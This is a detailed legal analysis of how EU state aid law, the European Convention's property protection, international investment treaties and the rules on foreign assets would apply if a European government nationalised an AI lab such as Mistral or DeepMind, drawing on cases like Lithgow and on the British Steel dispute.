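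A state's purchase or investment is not state aid if a private investor would have accepted the same terms. The state can show this most easily by investing at the same time as private investors, at the same price and with the same risks, if they supply a significant share of the money. Bpifrance's part in Mistral's €3 billion round would be easy to defend if it bought on those terms.

If private investors value a lab at €2 billion and the state pays €300 million for a tenth of it, the state pays €100 million too much. The extra is state aid to the lab if the money goes into the lab for new shares, and may be aid to the seller if the money goes to an existing shareholder. Legally required compensation for expropriation is not normally aid, since it only replaces what the owner has lost, but a deliberately generous price could be.

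State aid rules still apply after the state takes ownership. A nationalised lab might need billions of euros for its next model, and each injection of state money would have to pass the private investor test or qualify for an exception. The test would be hardest to pass where private investors had already refused to put in more money. The government could ask the Commission to approve the funding as support for research or for an important European project, but it would have to show why the market would not provide enough.

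Approval can also bring conditions that undo part of the nationalisation. When Germany rescued the gas company Uniper in 2022, the Commission approved up to €34.5 billion of new capital. In return, Germany agreed to make Uniper sell some businesses and to reduce its own stake to at most 25 per cent plus one share by the end of 2028. A government that wanted permanent control of an AI lab might find similar terms unacceptable.

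If a government pays unlawful aid, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest. A state-owned lab would then have to repay the state, its shareholder, even if it had already spent the money on chips and electricity.

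## The right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 1 of Protocol 1 protects property in Britain and in every member state of the European Union, but its text does not mention compensation. Early drafts did, until the British government and others objected. In *Lithgow and Others v. The United kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights decided that the article implies a right to compensation, because its protection would otherwise be "largely illusory and ineffective". The case concerned the aircraft and shipbuilding companies that Parliament nationalised in 1977, and the judgment is still the leading authority on what a state must pay when it nationalises an industry.

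A court applying Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 asks five questions in order. Does the owner have a possession? Did the state take it, or only control its use? Was the measure lawful? Did it serve the public interest? Did it strike a fair balance between the public and the owner? The last question decides most cases, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025).

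### What counts as a possession

The court interprets "possessions" broadly. It has applied the term to a home that a man built without permission beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Shares with economic value, copyright, business licences and the clientele that a professional practice has built up also qualify.

The European Court of Human Rights held in 2007 that even an application to register a trade mark is a possession. The American brewer Anheuser-Busch had applied to register "Budweiser" in Portugal in 1981. A Czech brewer objected, and the Portuguese courts eventually sided with it, relying on a treaty that Portugal had signed with Czechoslovakia in 1986. The Strasbourg court ruled against Anheuser-Busch despite recognising its possession, because the Portuguese courts had only settled a dispute between two rival brewers and had not done so arbitrarily.

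On that reasoning, model weights would almost certainly count as possessions. A lab can sell access to them or license them, and investors pay large sums for shares in the company that holds them.

Future income does not count as property until someone has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. The owner of an AI lab could not claim separate compensation for profits it hoped to make in 2030. But the price investors pay for the lab's shares today takes those hoped-for profits into account, so they affect compensation through the value of the shares.

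### Taken or only controlled

A state that takes property must normally pay for it. If the state only controls how the owner uses the property, lack of payment is only one factor in the fair balance. Governments therefore have a reason to describe their measures as control, but the court looks at the effect. The Greek navy, for example, built a base on private land in 1967 without formally expropriating it. The owners could not enter, sell or mortgage the land, so in 1993 the court treated it as expropriated.

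The leading case on interference that falls short of deprivation is *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). Stockholm held permits to expropriate two properties, one for 23 years and the other for eight, but never used them. The owners could not build on the properties in the meantime. They could still live in the buildings or sell them if they could find a buyer, so the court held that Sweden had not deprived them of their property. It still ruled against Sweden, by ten votes to nine, because the owners could neither have the permits shortened nor claim compensation. The court said they had borne "an individual and excessive burden", and judges have since used that phrase to decide whether an interference strikes a fair balance.

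An AI law modelled on the steel Act of 2025 would probably count as control, at least at first, because the owner would keep its shares and the court looks more favourably on temporary measures. This argument would weaken the longer the measures lasted, especially if ministers ran up debts in the company's name.

A state that controls the use of property without compensating the owner can still breach the article. Hungary lost a case in 2018 after its new state monopoly on distributing schoolbooks took customers from private distributors. A government that reserved all public AI contracts for its own lab might face the same complaint from private labs that had previously held such contracts.

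A government could more easily defend destroying a dangerous model. When the Belgian authorities slaughtered a company's cattle because they had brucellosis, a contagious disease, the court treated this as control of the use of property. It accepted in 2019 that the state could refuse compensation to the company, which had repeatedly broken animal health rules. A government could compare an unsafe model to the infected herd, but it would need good evidence of the danger, and the comparison would be weaker if the lab had followed every rule.

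A lab's owner would also have a weaker claim if it knew the risk when it invested. Sweden could revoke a permit to dig gravel without paying compensation because the law already allowed revocation when the owner began investing in the pit. If a statute required a licence to train large models and set out when ministers could withdraw it, later investors could not easily argue that a withdrawal was unexpected.

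In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), the police kept a man's computer server for seven and a half months while they investigated other people. Bulgaria lost, partly because the police could have copied the data they needed and returned the server. Copying would have been a mild measure for Pendov but could be a severe one for an AI lab, because a state that copied the lab's model weights and returned its machines would have acquired most of what makes the lab valuable.

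### Lawful and in the public interest

The law behind a taking must be public and precise enough for an owner to foresee its effects, with a lawyer's help if necessary. It must also give the owner a real chance to challenge the taking. Montenegro failed this test in 2020, in a case where a man had automatically lost two plots of land on the seashore. He could be compensated only after a formal expropriation, which the law did not clearly oblige the state to begin. British ministers took British Steel before writing the compensation rules, and they would risk a similar ruling if they put off those rules indefinitely.

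Slovenia lost a case in 2021 after its central bank had cancelled shares and bonds in failing banks without giving the investors an effective way to contest the decision. The government argued that the shares were worthless, but the court held that the article applied even if they were. Northern Rock's shareholders also received nothing, but they could argue their case before a valuer, a tribunal and several courts.

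A rule can also be a problem if it leaves judges no room to consider the circumstances. Ukraine lost a case in 2022 over a customs fine that always equalled the full value of the goods. The European Court of Human Rights' web page *Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* lists a judgment of 26 November 2026 on a related complaint from Veneto Banca. Italy had confiscated more from the bank than the profit from an insider-dealing offence, and its courts could not assess whether this was proportionate. But courts can still uphold fixed rules if the policy behind them is defensible, as happened with the valuation assumptions in *Grainger*, the Northern Rock case.

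States very rarely lose a case on the ground that taking property was not in the public interest. The applicants in *James and Others v. The United Kingdom*, a case before the European Court of Human Rights, were trustees, among them the sixth Duke of Westminster, whose family estate owns much of Belgravia in central London. A 1967 Act let tenants with long leases buy the freehold of their houses, often for much less than the market price. The trustees argued that transferring property between private individuals benefited only the tenants, some of whom resold at a large profit.

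In 1986 the court unanimously ruled against the trustees. Parliament believed that tenants who had paid for their houses over many years had a moral claim to them, and the judges said they would respect such a view unless it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The state did not have to prove that it had chosen the best solution. A government that took an AI lab and passed it to another private company could rely on this ruling.

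The exceptions mostly involve governments that could not explain their actions. Malta took some land and did nothing with it for 28 years. Moldova cancelled the licences of Megadat.com, its largest internet provider, because the company had failed to report a change of address, and could not show that it was following a consistent policy. A government that nationalised one lab for training very large models, but not a similar lab, would need to explain why it treated them differently.

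### Lithgow and the prices of 1974

Compensation is usually the hardest part of striking a fair balance. In *James*, the European Court of Human Rights set the general rule that a state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value, but may pay less than full market value to pursue economic reform or greater social justice. The Court considered how much less a state may pay in *Lithgow*, decided less than five months later.

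The state took the aircraft and shipbuilding companies in the spring and summer of 1977, but the Act based compensation on the value of their shares between 1 September 1973 and 28 February 1974. A listed share was valued at its average weekly price over those six months. Few of the companies were listed, so valuers had to estimate what shares in the others would have fetched if listed. The period ended on the day of the election that brought Labour to power, so the threat of nationalisation would not yet have distorted prices. Ministers also wanted a period near the middle of a long fall in the stock market.

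The government's accountants valued most profitable companies by multiplying the profit an investor would have known about by a ratio based on similar listed companies. The British Aircraft Corporation (BAC) had made £3.3 million after tax in 1972, and the accountants suggested a price of £31 million to £35 million, or about ten times that. But BAC's profit before tax rose from £6.6 million in 1972 to £53.6 million in 1977, and the two sides argued for three years over how much of this growth an investor could have foreseen in early 1974.

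The accountants valued some subsidiaries from the share price of their listed parent, which could produce odd results. Vosper Thornycroft, a warship builder, made £5.5 million before tax in 1976. The stock market had valued its whole parent company at only £4.5 million during the six months used for the valuation, and the owners eventually settled for £5.3 million, less than the business's 1976 profit.

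The seven companies in the case had these results. The government never accepted the owners' valuations.

| Company | Government accountants' estimate | Paid | Owners' valuation for 1977 | Paid as a share of owners' valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC | £31m–£35m | £95m | £350m | 27% |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £11.5m–£12.7m | £14.45m | £25m | 58% |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £2.8m–£3.2m | £6m | £16m | 38% |
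| Vosper Thornycroft | £4.2m–£4.6m | £5.3m | £37.7m | 14% |
| Kincaid | £3m–£3.3m | £3.8m | £18m | 21% |
| Brooke Marine | £0.9m–£1m | £1.8m | £5m | 36% |
| Hall Russell | £0.9m–£1m | £1.5m | £3.5m | 43% |

Sir William Lithgow based his valuation of Kincaid, an engine maker, on its assets, whereas most of the other owners used profits and added a premium for control. The payment for BAC excludes £19.7 million that the government deducted because the company had paid dividends that the Act did not allow.

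The first of the owners' three general complaints was that the Act ignored their companies' growth after February 1974. The court replied that Parliament had to fix a common formula in advance, and that the state had also accepted the risk that companies would decline. It added that government support might have contributed to the growth. The argument about risk was weak, because ministers had dropped one shipbuilder, Drypool, from the bill when it became insolvent. The court noted this but thought a single exception did not matter much.

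The owners also objected that the Act made no allowance for inflation. Retail prices rose by about 84 per cent between January 1974 and June 1977, and share prices rose by less. Shares worth £10 million in February 1974 would have been worth about £14 million in July 1977 if they had followed the main share index, and £18.4 million if they had kept up with retail prices. The Act paid £10 million, plus interest from the day of the transfer. The court pointed out that other investors had not been protected against inflation either. That justified refusing the owners £18.4 million, but it did not explain why they should not have had £14 million. On that, the court said only that nobody could have predicted the market, and that the fixed price would have protected the owners if share prices had fallen.

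Finally, the owners wanted a premium for control. They calculated that successful takeover bidders in early 1977 had paid on average 34 per cent more than the previous market price. The court answered that nationalisation is not a takeover bid. It doubted that anyone would have bought such large stakes in these industries, and found that the state could reasonably pay every shareholder the same price per share.

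The government won by thirteen votes to five on the complaint about growth and by seventeen to one on the other complaints about compensation. The five dissenters accepted the formula but thought the Act should have allowed for the delay of about eighteen months in Parliament. They agreed that a state had a wide discretion over price, but said that the gap between plunder and fair payment was vast and that the court could not leave the limits of that discretion "completely undefined". They considered the results for Kincaid, Vosper Thornycroft and Brooke Marine unreasonable if the owners' figures were correct.

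The dissenters had the better argument on growth, because Parliament could have let an arbitrator adjust the price without abandoning the formula. The House of Lords had proposed something similar in 1976, but the government rejected it.

The Conservative government elected in 1979 called the compensation terms "grossly unfair to some of the companies" but kept them, because many people had already sold their shares on the basis of those terms. It then defended the terms in Strasbourg and, according to a speech in the Lords (Hansard, 1986), asked the court to declare that the compensation had been "prompt, adequate and effective". Another peer in the same debate called some judges' interpretation of the article "perverse".

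A government could not safely copy the *Lithgow* formula for an AI lab. The formula based compensation on the shipbuilders' value during a six-month period that ended more than three years before they were nationalised. If Mistral were nationalised today, a valuation that old would price it as a start-up a few months old. The court also justified its deference by the difficulty of valuing a whole industry under one formula, which a government taking a single lab would not face.

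### When states had to pay more

The court is stricter when a state takes one person's property outside any wider reform. The Scordino family lost building land in southern Italy to a housing scheme. An Italian law passed after the expropriation cut their compensation to about half the market value, and the state then taxed it. In 2006 the court ruled that this was too little. The expropriation was not part of an economic or political reform, so the family should have received full market value.

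If a government nationalised a single AI lab, the owner would cite *Scordino* and the government would cite *Lithgow*. The owner would probably have the better case if the lab was financially healthy and the government did not nationalise its rivals. The government's case would be stronger if the takeover was part of a broader programme, such as bringing all large-scale AI training under public control. A government may therefore be entitled to pay less for each company when it nationalises more of the industry.

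At the other extreme, the court found in *Vistiņš and Perepjolkins v. Latvia* (2012) that compensation was far too low. Latvia had expropriated land in the port of Riga and paid one owner about €850 and the other about €13,500, based on values from 1940. The men had received the land as gifts only a few years earlier, and the government thought they did not deserve a windfall. In 2014 the court awarded them about €1.2 million in total.

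A state can lose a case and still pay much less than the owner wanted. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, recorded that Greece took the estates of its former royal family by statute in 1994 without compensation. According to the court, the former king, Constantine, argued for full compensation because the taking was not part of any economic or social programme. But the court had already accepted that a change from monarchy to republic could justify paying less. Agence Europe (2002) reported that the court awarded him €12 million, his sister €900,000 and his aunt €300,000. The Irish Times' *Greece must pay €12m compensation to ex-king* reported that the Greek prime minister was pleased to point out that Constantine had hoped for €500 million.

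In 2014 the court made its largest award, ordering Russia to pay about €1.87 billion to the shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russian officials had imposed huge tax bills on Yukos, auctioned its main production business in 2004 and put the company into liquidation. The court had accepted in 2011 that Russia could collect tax, but found that it had applied some penalties retroactively, charged an excessive enforcement fee and rushed the sale without properly considering ways to keep the company in business. Russia has not paid, and it left the Convention system in 2022.

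A state can take property without compensation only in exceptional circumstances. *Jahn and Others v. Germany* (2005) concerned farmland that East Germany had given to small farmers after the Second World War. In 1990, East Germany's last unelected parliament turned the heirs' limited rights into full ownership. Two years later, reunified Germany took the land back without compensation from heirs who were not farming it. The court allowed this by eleven votes to six, because the heirs had received a windfall from a transitional regime and Germany had corrected it quickly. Latvia's government tried to rely on this ruling against Vistiņš and Perepjolkins, but the court found no comparable injustice to correct.

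An AI lab's owners could hardly be compared with those heirs unless the state had given them the lab. Northern Rock's shareholders received nothing for a different reason, namely that their shares had no value without public support.

Compensation must also reflect everything the state takes. In 2017 the court held that when Germany expropriated land with a working quarry on it, the compensation had to reflect the quarry business as well as the land. If a government seized a lab's data centre and acquired the models with it, it would have to pay for the models as well as the building and chips.

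Compensation can be unfair if it is paid too late, even when the amount is fair. In *Lithgow*, the court accepted that Vickers had waited more than three years for its final payment, because interest was accruing and the government had paid most of the sum earlier. In a Greek case, the court found a wait of 75 years too long.

### Which shareholders can complain

If the state takes shares, the shareholders can complain, because they have lost their own property. If it takes the company's assets, or tells the company what to do, the company normally has to bring the case. In 2020 the court rejected a complaint from shareholders of two Hungarian banks, which the state had placed under outside supervision, because the shareholders still had their shares and votes and the banks could have gone to court themselves.

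A shareholder may complain in two exceptional situations. The first is when the shareholder and the company are so closely identified that separating them would be artificial, as with a sole owner. The second is when the company cannot realistically bring the case, for instance because a state-appointed administrator controls it and will not sue.

DeepMind Technologies has a single shareholder, another Alphabet company, so Alphabet could probably get a case heard whichever way the state took over the business. Mistral's minority investors would have more difficulty if the French state took only the company's assets, because they would have to rely on Mistral to sue.

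Parliament can also require shareholders to negotiate compensation through a single representative. Under the 1977 Act, one representative negotiated for all of Kincaid's shareholders. Sir William Lithgow, who owned about 28 per cent of the ordinary shares, thought the price too low, but the others accepted the offer. The court held, by fourteen votes to four, that this system did not deny him access to a tribunal. A similar system could spare a government separate lawsuits from every fund and employee with shares in an AI lab.

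### War and emergency

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend some of its obligations, including those on property, during a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Lawyers call this derogation. The state may suspend them only as far as the emergency strictly requires, and it must notify the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs.

After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine derogated from parts of the Convention, including Article 1 of Protocol 1. That November it took over shares in five strategic companies, among them the aircraft-engine maker Motor Sich, and said it would return the shares or pay for them after the war.

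British judges can examine a derogation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords accepted that there was an emergency but quashed the derogation order, because the detention power went further than the emergency required and was discriminatory, since it applied only to foreigners.

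If an AI system were attacking hospitals or power stations, ministers could make a good case for derogating from the right to property in order to seize the data centre where it was running. They would find it harder to justify never compensating the owner, because withholding payment would not stop the attack and the state could pay once the danger had passed.

### What a British court can do

The Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to read legislation, as far as possible, in a way that respects the Convention. Under an older common-law rule, judges also presume that Parliament did not mean to take property without compensation unless it clearly said so. Courts would therefore tend to read vague wording in a nationalisation Act in the owner's favour.

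If the wording of a nationalisation Act is too clear for a court to interpret it compatibly with the Convention, the High Court or a higher court can declare the Act incompatible, but the declaration does not entitle the owner to compensation. Governments have nearly always changed the law after a final declaration, but they do not have to.

If a minister breaches a Convention right and no Act of Parliament required the breach, a judge can quash the decision or regulations and award damages if needed for a fair remedy. The remedy therefore depends on whether the rules on price are in the Act or in regulations made under it. Jingye could ask a court to quash the compensation regulations for British Steel if it thought them unfair, but if Parliament had put the same rules in the Act, the court could only make a declaration of incompatibility.

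A government that wanted to pay very little for an AI lab would therefore be safer putting the valuation assumptions in the Act itself. But the minister in charge of the bill would have to tell Parliament either that it is compatible with the Convention or that they cannot say it is, and opponents would use the second statement against the bill.

An owner who loses in the British courts has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The case may take years, and the state would keep the lab in the meantime.

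### If Britain left the Convention

The Conservative Party announced in October 2025 that it would take Britain out of the Convention if it won the next election, and Reform UK has promised the same. Both parties want to leave mainly because of immigration. The Labour government has said it will stay and try to change how courts apply the Convention in migration cases.

A state that leaves the Convention must give six months' notice, and the European Court of Human Rights can still hear complaints about what the state did before it left. Parliament would have to repeal the Human Rights Act separately, and until it did, British judges could go on applying the rights listed in it.

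If both were gone, an owner could still ask a British court to quash a minister's decision that went beyond the nationalisation Act or followed an unfair procedure. Judges would also still presume that Parliament intended to pay compensation. But Parliament could override that presumption with clear wording, as it overrode Burmah Oil's right to compensation in 1965, and no court could then declare the Act incompatible with the owner's rights. Foreign owners such as Alphabet might still have claims under international law. British shareholders generally would not, so they would depend on Parliament's willingness to pay.

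## Foreign owners and assets held abroad

Foreign owners can rely on rules of international law that do not protect shareholders whose own state nationalises their company. A multinational also keeps much of its property in other countries, where a British or French nationalisation law may have no effect.

### Why the Convention treats foreigners differently

Article 1 of Protocol 1 lets a state take property only under conditions set by law "and by the general principles of international law". The Duke of Westminster's trustees argued in *James* that these principles entitled them to full compensation. The Strasbourg court disagreed because the principles had developed to protect foreigners, and the states that signed the Protocol had not meant to extend them to their own citizens. Sir William Lithgow and the other shipbuilding owners made the same argument a few months later and also lost.

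The court reasoned that foreigners usually cannot vote for the parliament that takes their property, and that a state may have good reason to ask more of its own people. This reasoning applies better to foreign individuals than to Alphabet, since no company has a vote and Alphabet can lobby ministers at least as well as a British firm can. But the rule covers companies too, and it lets a foreign owner argue international law in Strasbourg without first persuading its own government to take up the case.

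Alphabet might still have trouble qualifying as the foreign owner. The shares in DeepMind Technologies belong to DeepMind Holdings, another British company, so if ministers took those shares, the company directly losing them would be British. In 1970 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, refused to let Belgium claim for Belgian shareholders in Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that had lost its Spanish business in bankruptcy proceedings. The court held that only Canada could bring that claim. Lawyers have long proposed an exception for cases where the company has the nationality of the state that harmed it, since otherwise no government could bring a claim. In 2007 the court refused Guinea's request to apply such an exception.

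### Full or appropriate compensation

Governments have disagreed for almost a century about how much international law requires them to pay foreign owners whose property they take. In August 1938, after Mexico had redistributed American-owned farmland, the US government told it that every expropriation required "prompt, adequate and effective" payment, where "adequate" means full value. Mexico replied that no rule required compensation, immediate or deferred, for a general redistribution of land. *The Protection of Property Rights in Commercial Treaties of the United States* (1965) quotes both governments' notes and argues that treaties became more important to investors as more countries adopted Mexico's view.

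In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly chose the term "appropriate" compensation, which both camps could support because they understood it differently. Two years later the US Supreme Court said that few questions in international law divided opinion so much.

Since then most investment treaties have required market value, and tribunals usually award it. But a treaty binds only the states that signed it, so a government can still argue that the general law requires less, particularly for takings that are part of a broad reform. That argument would be weak if the government took a single profitable AI lab. It would also be awkward for British ministers, because their predecessors wrote the American formula into most of the treaties that protect British investors abroad. How a state pays could also cause trouble. The fifteen-year bonds that France issued in 1982 were hardly prompt payment,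 although shareholders could sell them at once.

### Jingye's claim under the 1986 treaty

Jingye can rely on a treaty as well as the general law. The UK Government's *Agreement concerning the Promotion and Reciprocal Protection of Investments* (1986), signed with China, allows nationalisation only for a public purpose related to the nationalising country's internal needs, and only with "reasonable compensation". The treaty defines this as the "real value" of the investment, with interest until the state pays.

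The treaty also covers the method ministers chose for British Steel, a property transfer that left Jingye with its shares in the old company. Under the treaty, a state that takes a local company's assets must ensure reasonable compensation for the company's Chinese shareholders. The government might object that Jingye bought the business through a British holding company and that the treaty does not mention indirect ownership. Jingye could answer that its shares in the holding company are themselves an investment, a term the treaty defines very broadly.

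Jingye paid about £53 million for British Steel in March 2020, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026), although its holding company recorded paying £30 million in cash for the assets. Caixin's *Chinese Owner of British Steel Seeks Compensation From U.K. After State Takeover* (2026) puts Jingye's lost investment at £1.2 billion, the sum it had promised to invest when it bought the company. Jingye (2026) insisted in a formal statement on 21 July that it could document every part of its investment. But the treaty compensates an investor for what the investment was worth, and a steelworks that loses money every day may have been worth far less than £1.2 billion, even if Jingye spent that much on it.

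Jingye says it rescued British Steel, made it profitable within a year, and lost all control and economic benefit in April 2025. It accuses ministers of breaking a commitment to help pay for cleaner steelmaking, but this is hard to reconcile with the £500 million offer it rejected in March 2025. It also complains that ministers refused to pay because they thought British Steel had "no value". Ministers have left the independent valuer to decide what the company was worth.

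In Haynes Boone's *Kurek in The i Paper* (2026), the lawyer Philipp Kurek expects the two sides to argue over whether the business's losses, liabilities and need for further funding outweighed the value of its assets and its realistic prospects. He also points out that the British valuation may not be final, because the treaty has its own standard. An Act of Parliament could set the compensation at nil in British law and still leave the government owing money under the treaty.

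The outcome may depend on the valuation date. The treaty requires an investment to be valued as it stood immediately before the expropriation, or the prospect of it, became public knowledge. If that was in April 2025, the valuer should ignore the hundreds of millions of pounds that British Steel later owed the Crown. If it was in May 2026, when ministers introduced the nationalisation bill, the valuer would include that debt, which could reduce Jingye's claim to nothing. The earlier date is better for Jingye, but its claim might still be small because British Steel was already losing a lot of money.

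### What an arbitrator could decide

The UK-China investment treaty allows international arbitration only for disputes about "an amount of compensation". Wolters Kluwer's *The British Steel Takeover and the UK-China Bilateral Investment Treaty*, written before the transfer in 2026, describes how tribunals have disagreed about similar clauses in other Chinese treaties.

| Case | Treaty | Could the tribunal decide whether an expropriation had happened? |
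|---|---|---|
| Tza Yap Shum v Peru, 2009 | China–Peru | Yes |
| Beijing Urban v Yemen, 2017 | China–Yemen | Yes |
| Beijing Shougang v Mongolia, 2017 | China–Mongolia | No |
| AsiaPhos v China, 2023 | China–Singapore | No, by a majority |

The treaties with Mongolia and Singapore let either side take investment disputes to national courts, and both tribunals relied on this when they read their powers narrowly. The British treaty's arbitration clause does not mention national courts, so Wolters Kluwer thinks a tribunal might read its powers more broadly. The government could reply that another article gives the owner a right to have a British court or other independent body review "his or its case" as well as the valuation.

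This dispute would have been central if ministers had only taken control of British Steel. But they nationalised it in July 2026, so Jingye can simply ask a tribunal to set the compensation. To argue for the April 2025 valuation date, it would only have to show that the public already knew then that an expropriation was coming, not that one had taken place.

The clause could still exclude Jingye's other complaints, such as a claim that ministers negotiated unfairly. The treaty requires "fair and equitable treatment", but that claim is not obviously about an amount of compensation. The Chinese government could pursue the claim, since the treaty provides separately for arbitration between the two states.

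Jingye announced on 11 June that it had begun consultations under the treaty, Caixin reports. An investor must wait six months after giving written notice of a dispute before going to arbitration. If Jingye gave notice on the day of its announcement, it could begin arbitration from about 11 December 2026. The government might object that Jingye must start again because it gave notice before the transfer on 16 July. In its most recent public statement, on 25 August, Jingye again demanded compensation for all its losses, according to Arnoldi. It has so far only reserved its right to arbitrate.

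Leaving the treaty would not help ministers. They would have to give twelve months' notice, and existing investments would keep their protection for another fifteen years.

### What protects American owners

No comparable treaty between the United States and Britain protects Alphabet. The two governments negotiated a free trade agreement after Brexit but never concluded it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2025). The deal they announced in May 2025 covers tariffs and certain other trade issues, according to the service's 2026 report of the same title. It does not give American investors a right to arbitration.

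There is also a commercial treaty from 1815, which American officials still rely on when they grant visas to British investors. It guarantees "merchants and traders" protection and security for their commerce but sets no standard of compensation, and an American company would struggle to base a claim on it.

If ministers nationalised DeepMind Technologies, Alphabet could go to the British courts and then the European Court of Human Rights, or ask the US government to press for compensation. The US government could threaten tariffs whether or not it had a good legal claim, and British ministers would probably worry more about tariffs than about a court judgment several years away.

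Alphabet might try to get treaty protection by moving its British shares to a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with Britain, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris put its Australian cigarette business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging, and then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of the treaty.

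Americans who invest in Mistral are better protected. France and the United States signed a convention of establishment on 25 November 1959, and it took effect on 21 December 1960, according to the Monthly Catalog's *Establishment, convention, with protocol and joint declaration, between United States and France*. Lecanuet (1960) told the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* that Article 4 forbids discriminatory measures against American investors' acquired rights. The article allows expropriation only in the public interest and with fair compensation, and a protocol extends this rule to nationalisation.

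Many American treaties of the period required the "full equivalent" of the property. The French treaty omits "full", but *The Protection of Property Rights in Commercial Treaties of the United States* argues persuasively that "equivalent" already means full value, and that the negotiators probably dropped "full" to avoid conflict with domestic law. The treaty also covers interests that Americans hold indirectly, so if France took Mistral's assets and left its shareholders with an empty company, NVIDIA and a16z could still claim compensation, however small their stakes.

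The French convention does not let an investor start an arbitration against the state. Only the US government could take France to the ICJ, and it lost the one similar case about a factory. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the plant of ELSI, an electronics company that the American group Raytheon had decided to close. The United States sued Italy under a 1948 treaty, and in 1989 the court ruled for Italy, mainly because ELSI had been so short of money that Raytheon could not show the requisition had caused its losses.

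American investors in Mistral could instead rely on the convention in a French court, because the French constitution ranks a ratified treaty above a statute. British courts cannot apply an investment treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law. The French government may prefer to avoid the argument, as it did in 1982. It left the computer and telephone businesses of the American companies Honeywell and ITT out of that year's nationalisation law and negotiated over them separately.

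ASML, Mistral's Dutch shareholder, could not use investment arbitration against France. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that such arbitration between an investor from one member state and the government of another is incompatible with EU law.

### Paribas and its Swiss bank

Treaties affect what a state owes for property it takes, but they do not help it take property in another country, as the French government found in 1981.

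Paribas, one of the two financial groups on the nationalisation list, owned a majority of a Geneva bank, Paribas (Suisse). While deputies were debating the bill, Paribas let friendly investors acquire part of its stake. In October, with backing from foreign allies of Paribas's managers, the Swiss holding company Pargesa made an offer for the Swiss bank's shares. The French parent ended up with a minority stake. Its chairman, Pierre Moussa, resigned that month as the affair became public.

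When the French state acquired Paribas in 1982, it got only what the company still owned, which no longer included control of the Swiss bank. French ministers could do little about this because the shares were in a Swiss company, the buyer, Pargesa, was also Swiss, and the nationalisation law had not been passed at the time of the sale. The British aircraft and shipbuilding Act let the state recover assets that owners had transferred before the takeover, but a similar French rule would have worked only if a Swiss court had ordered Pargesa to return the shares.

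The Paribas managers needed a friendly buyer because the group's parent company was French. Alphabet would not need one, because it is an American parent company and a British Act that nationalised DeepMind Technologies would not give the state control of any company above it.

### What an English court did with Rumasa

Courts generally accept that a foreign state can change who owns property inside its borders, but not outside them. Difficult cases arise when a state takes ownership of a company at home and then uses that company to claim property abroad.

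In 1983 Spain seized the Rumasa group by decree. The group included Williams & Humbert, an English company that sold Dry Sack sherry. In the 1970s the Ruiz-Mateos family, which then owned Rumasa, had arranged for the sherry's trade marks to pass to a Jersey company. After the seizure, Williams & Humbert sued in England to recover the trade marks. The family argued that Williams & Humbert was asking the English court to enforce a Spanish confiscation.

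The House of Lords rejected this argument in *Williams and Humbert v W and H Trade Marks* (1986). The argument had some force, because the Spanish government would benefit if the claim succeeded and nobody would have brought the claim without the decree. But Spain had completed its expropriation in Spain by taking Rumasa's shares there. Williams & Humbert was still the same English company, and any right it had to the trade marks existed before the decree. The judges decided only that the family could not use the expropriation as a defence, and did not rule on who owned the marks.

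The result would have been different if the Spanish decree had been written to transfer British trade marks directly. In *Peer International v Termidor* (2003), the Court of Appeal refused to recognise a Cuban law so far as it transferred British copyright in Cuban songs. The same rule applies to friendly governments. During the Second World War, the Dutch government in exile issued a decree taking ownership of certain property belonging to people in the occupied Netherlands, and an English judge later held that the decree had not transferred gold in London.

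English courts may also refuse to recognise a foreign state's taking of property within its own territory if it gravely breaches human rights or international law. They refused to recognise Iraq's 1990 seizure of Kuwait Airways' aircraft on this ground. A British or French nationalisation with a serious compensation process would fall far short of such a breach.

### Why American courts protect property in the United States

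American courts also look first at where the property was. Under the act of state doctrine, they generally do not question a foreign government's taking of property in its own territory. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to sugar that Cuba had expropriated from a mostly American-owned company. Congress soon limited the ruling's effect on takings that break international law.

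American courts give effect to a foreign measure against property in the United States only if it is consistent with American law and policy. After the revolution of 1958, Iraq's new government confiscated all the property of the murdered King Faisal II, including money and investments in New York. In 1965 a federal appeals court refused to hand over the New York assets because confiscation without payment was contrary to the American constitution.

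Owners have kept American trade marks in the same way. After Cuba took over a brewing company, its exiled owner tried to restart the business in the United States but could not raise enough money. In *Maltina v. Cawy Bottling* (1972), another federal appeals court held that the seizure had not deprived him of the American rights to the "Cristal" brand.

These rulings are meant to stop foreign states from taking American property without paying for it. An American court would therefore be more likely to respect a European government's nationalisation of a lab if the government paid fair value, though it still might not. A government that paid low compensation might lose the lab's American assets.

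### The rule for shares, patents and data

The law normally treats a company's shares as located where the company is incorporated. Patents are located in the country that granted them. Data is harder to locate because the same file can be stored in several countries at once.

| Asset | What a British nationalisation law could do | What it could not do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a British company | Make the state the owner, with power to appoint directors | Give control of the company's foreign parent |
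| Shares in an American subsidiary | Let the state vote them through a British company that it has taken | Transfer them directly from an American owner |
| Patents | Transfer British patents | Transfer American or French patents |
| Copyright in code | Transfer British copyright | Transfer copyright in other countries |
| Data and model weights | Take copies in Britain and order people there to hand over others | Remove copies from a foreign company's computers |

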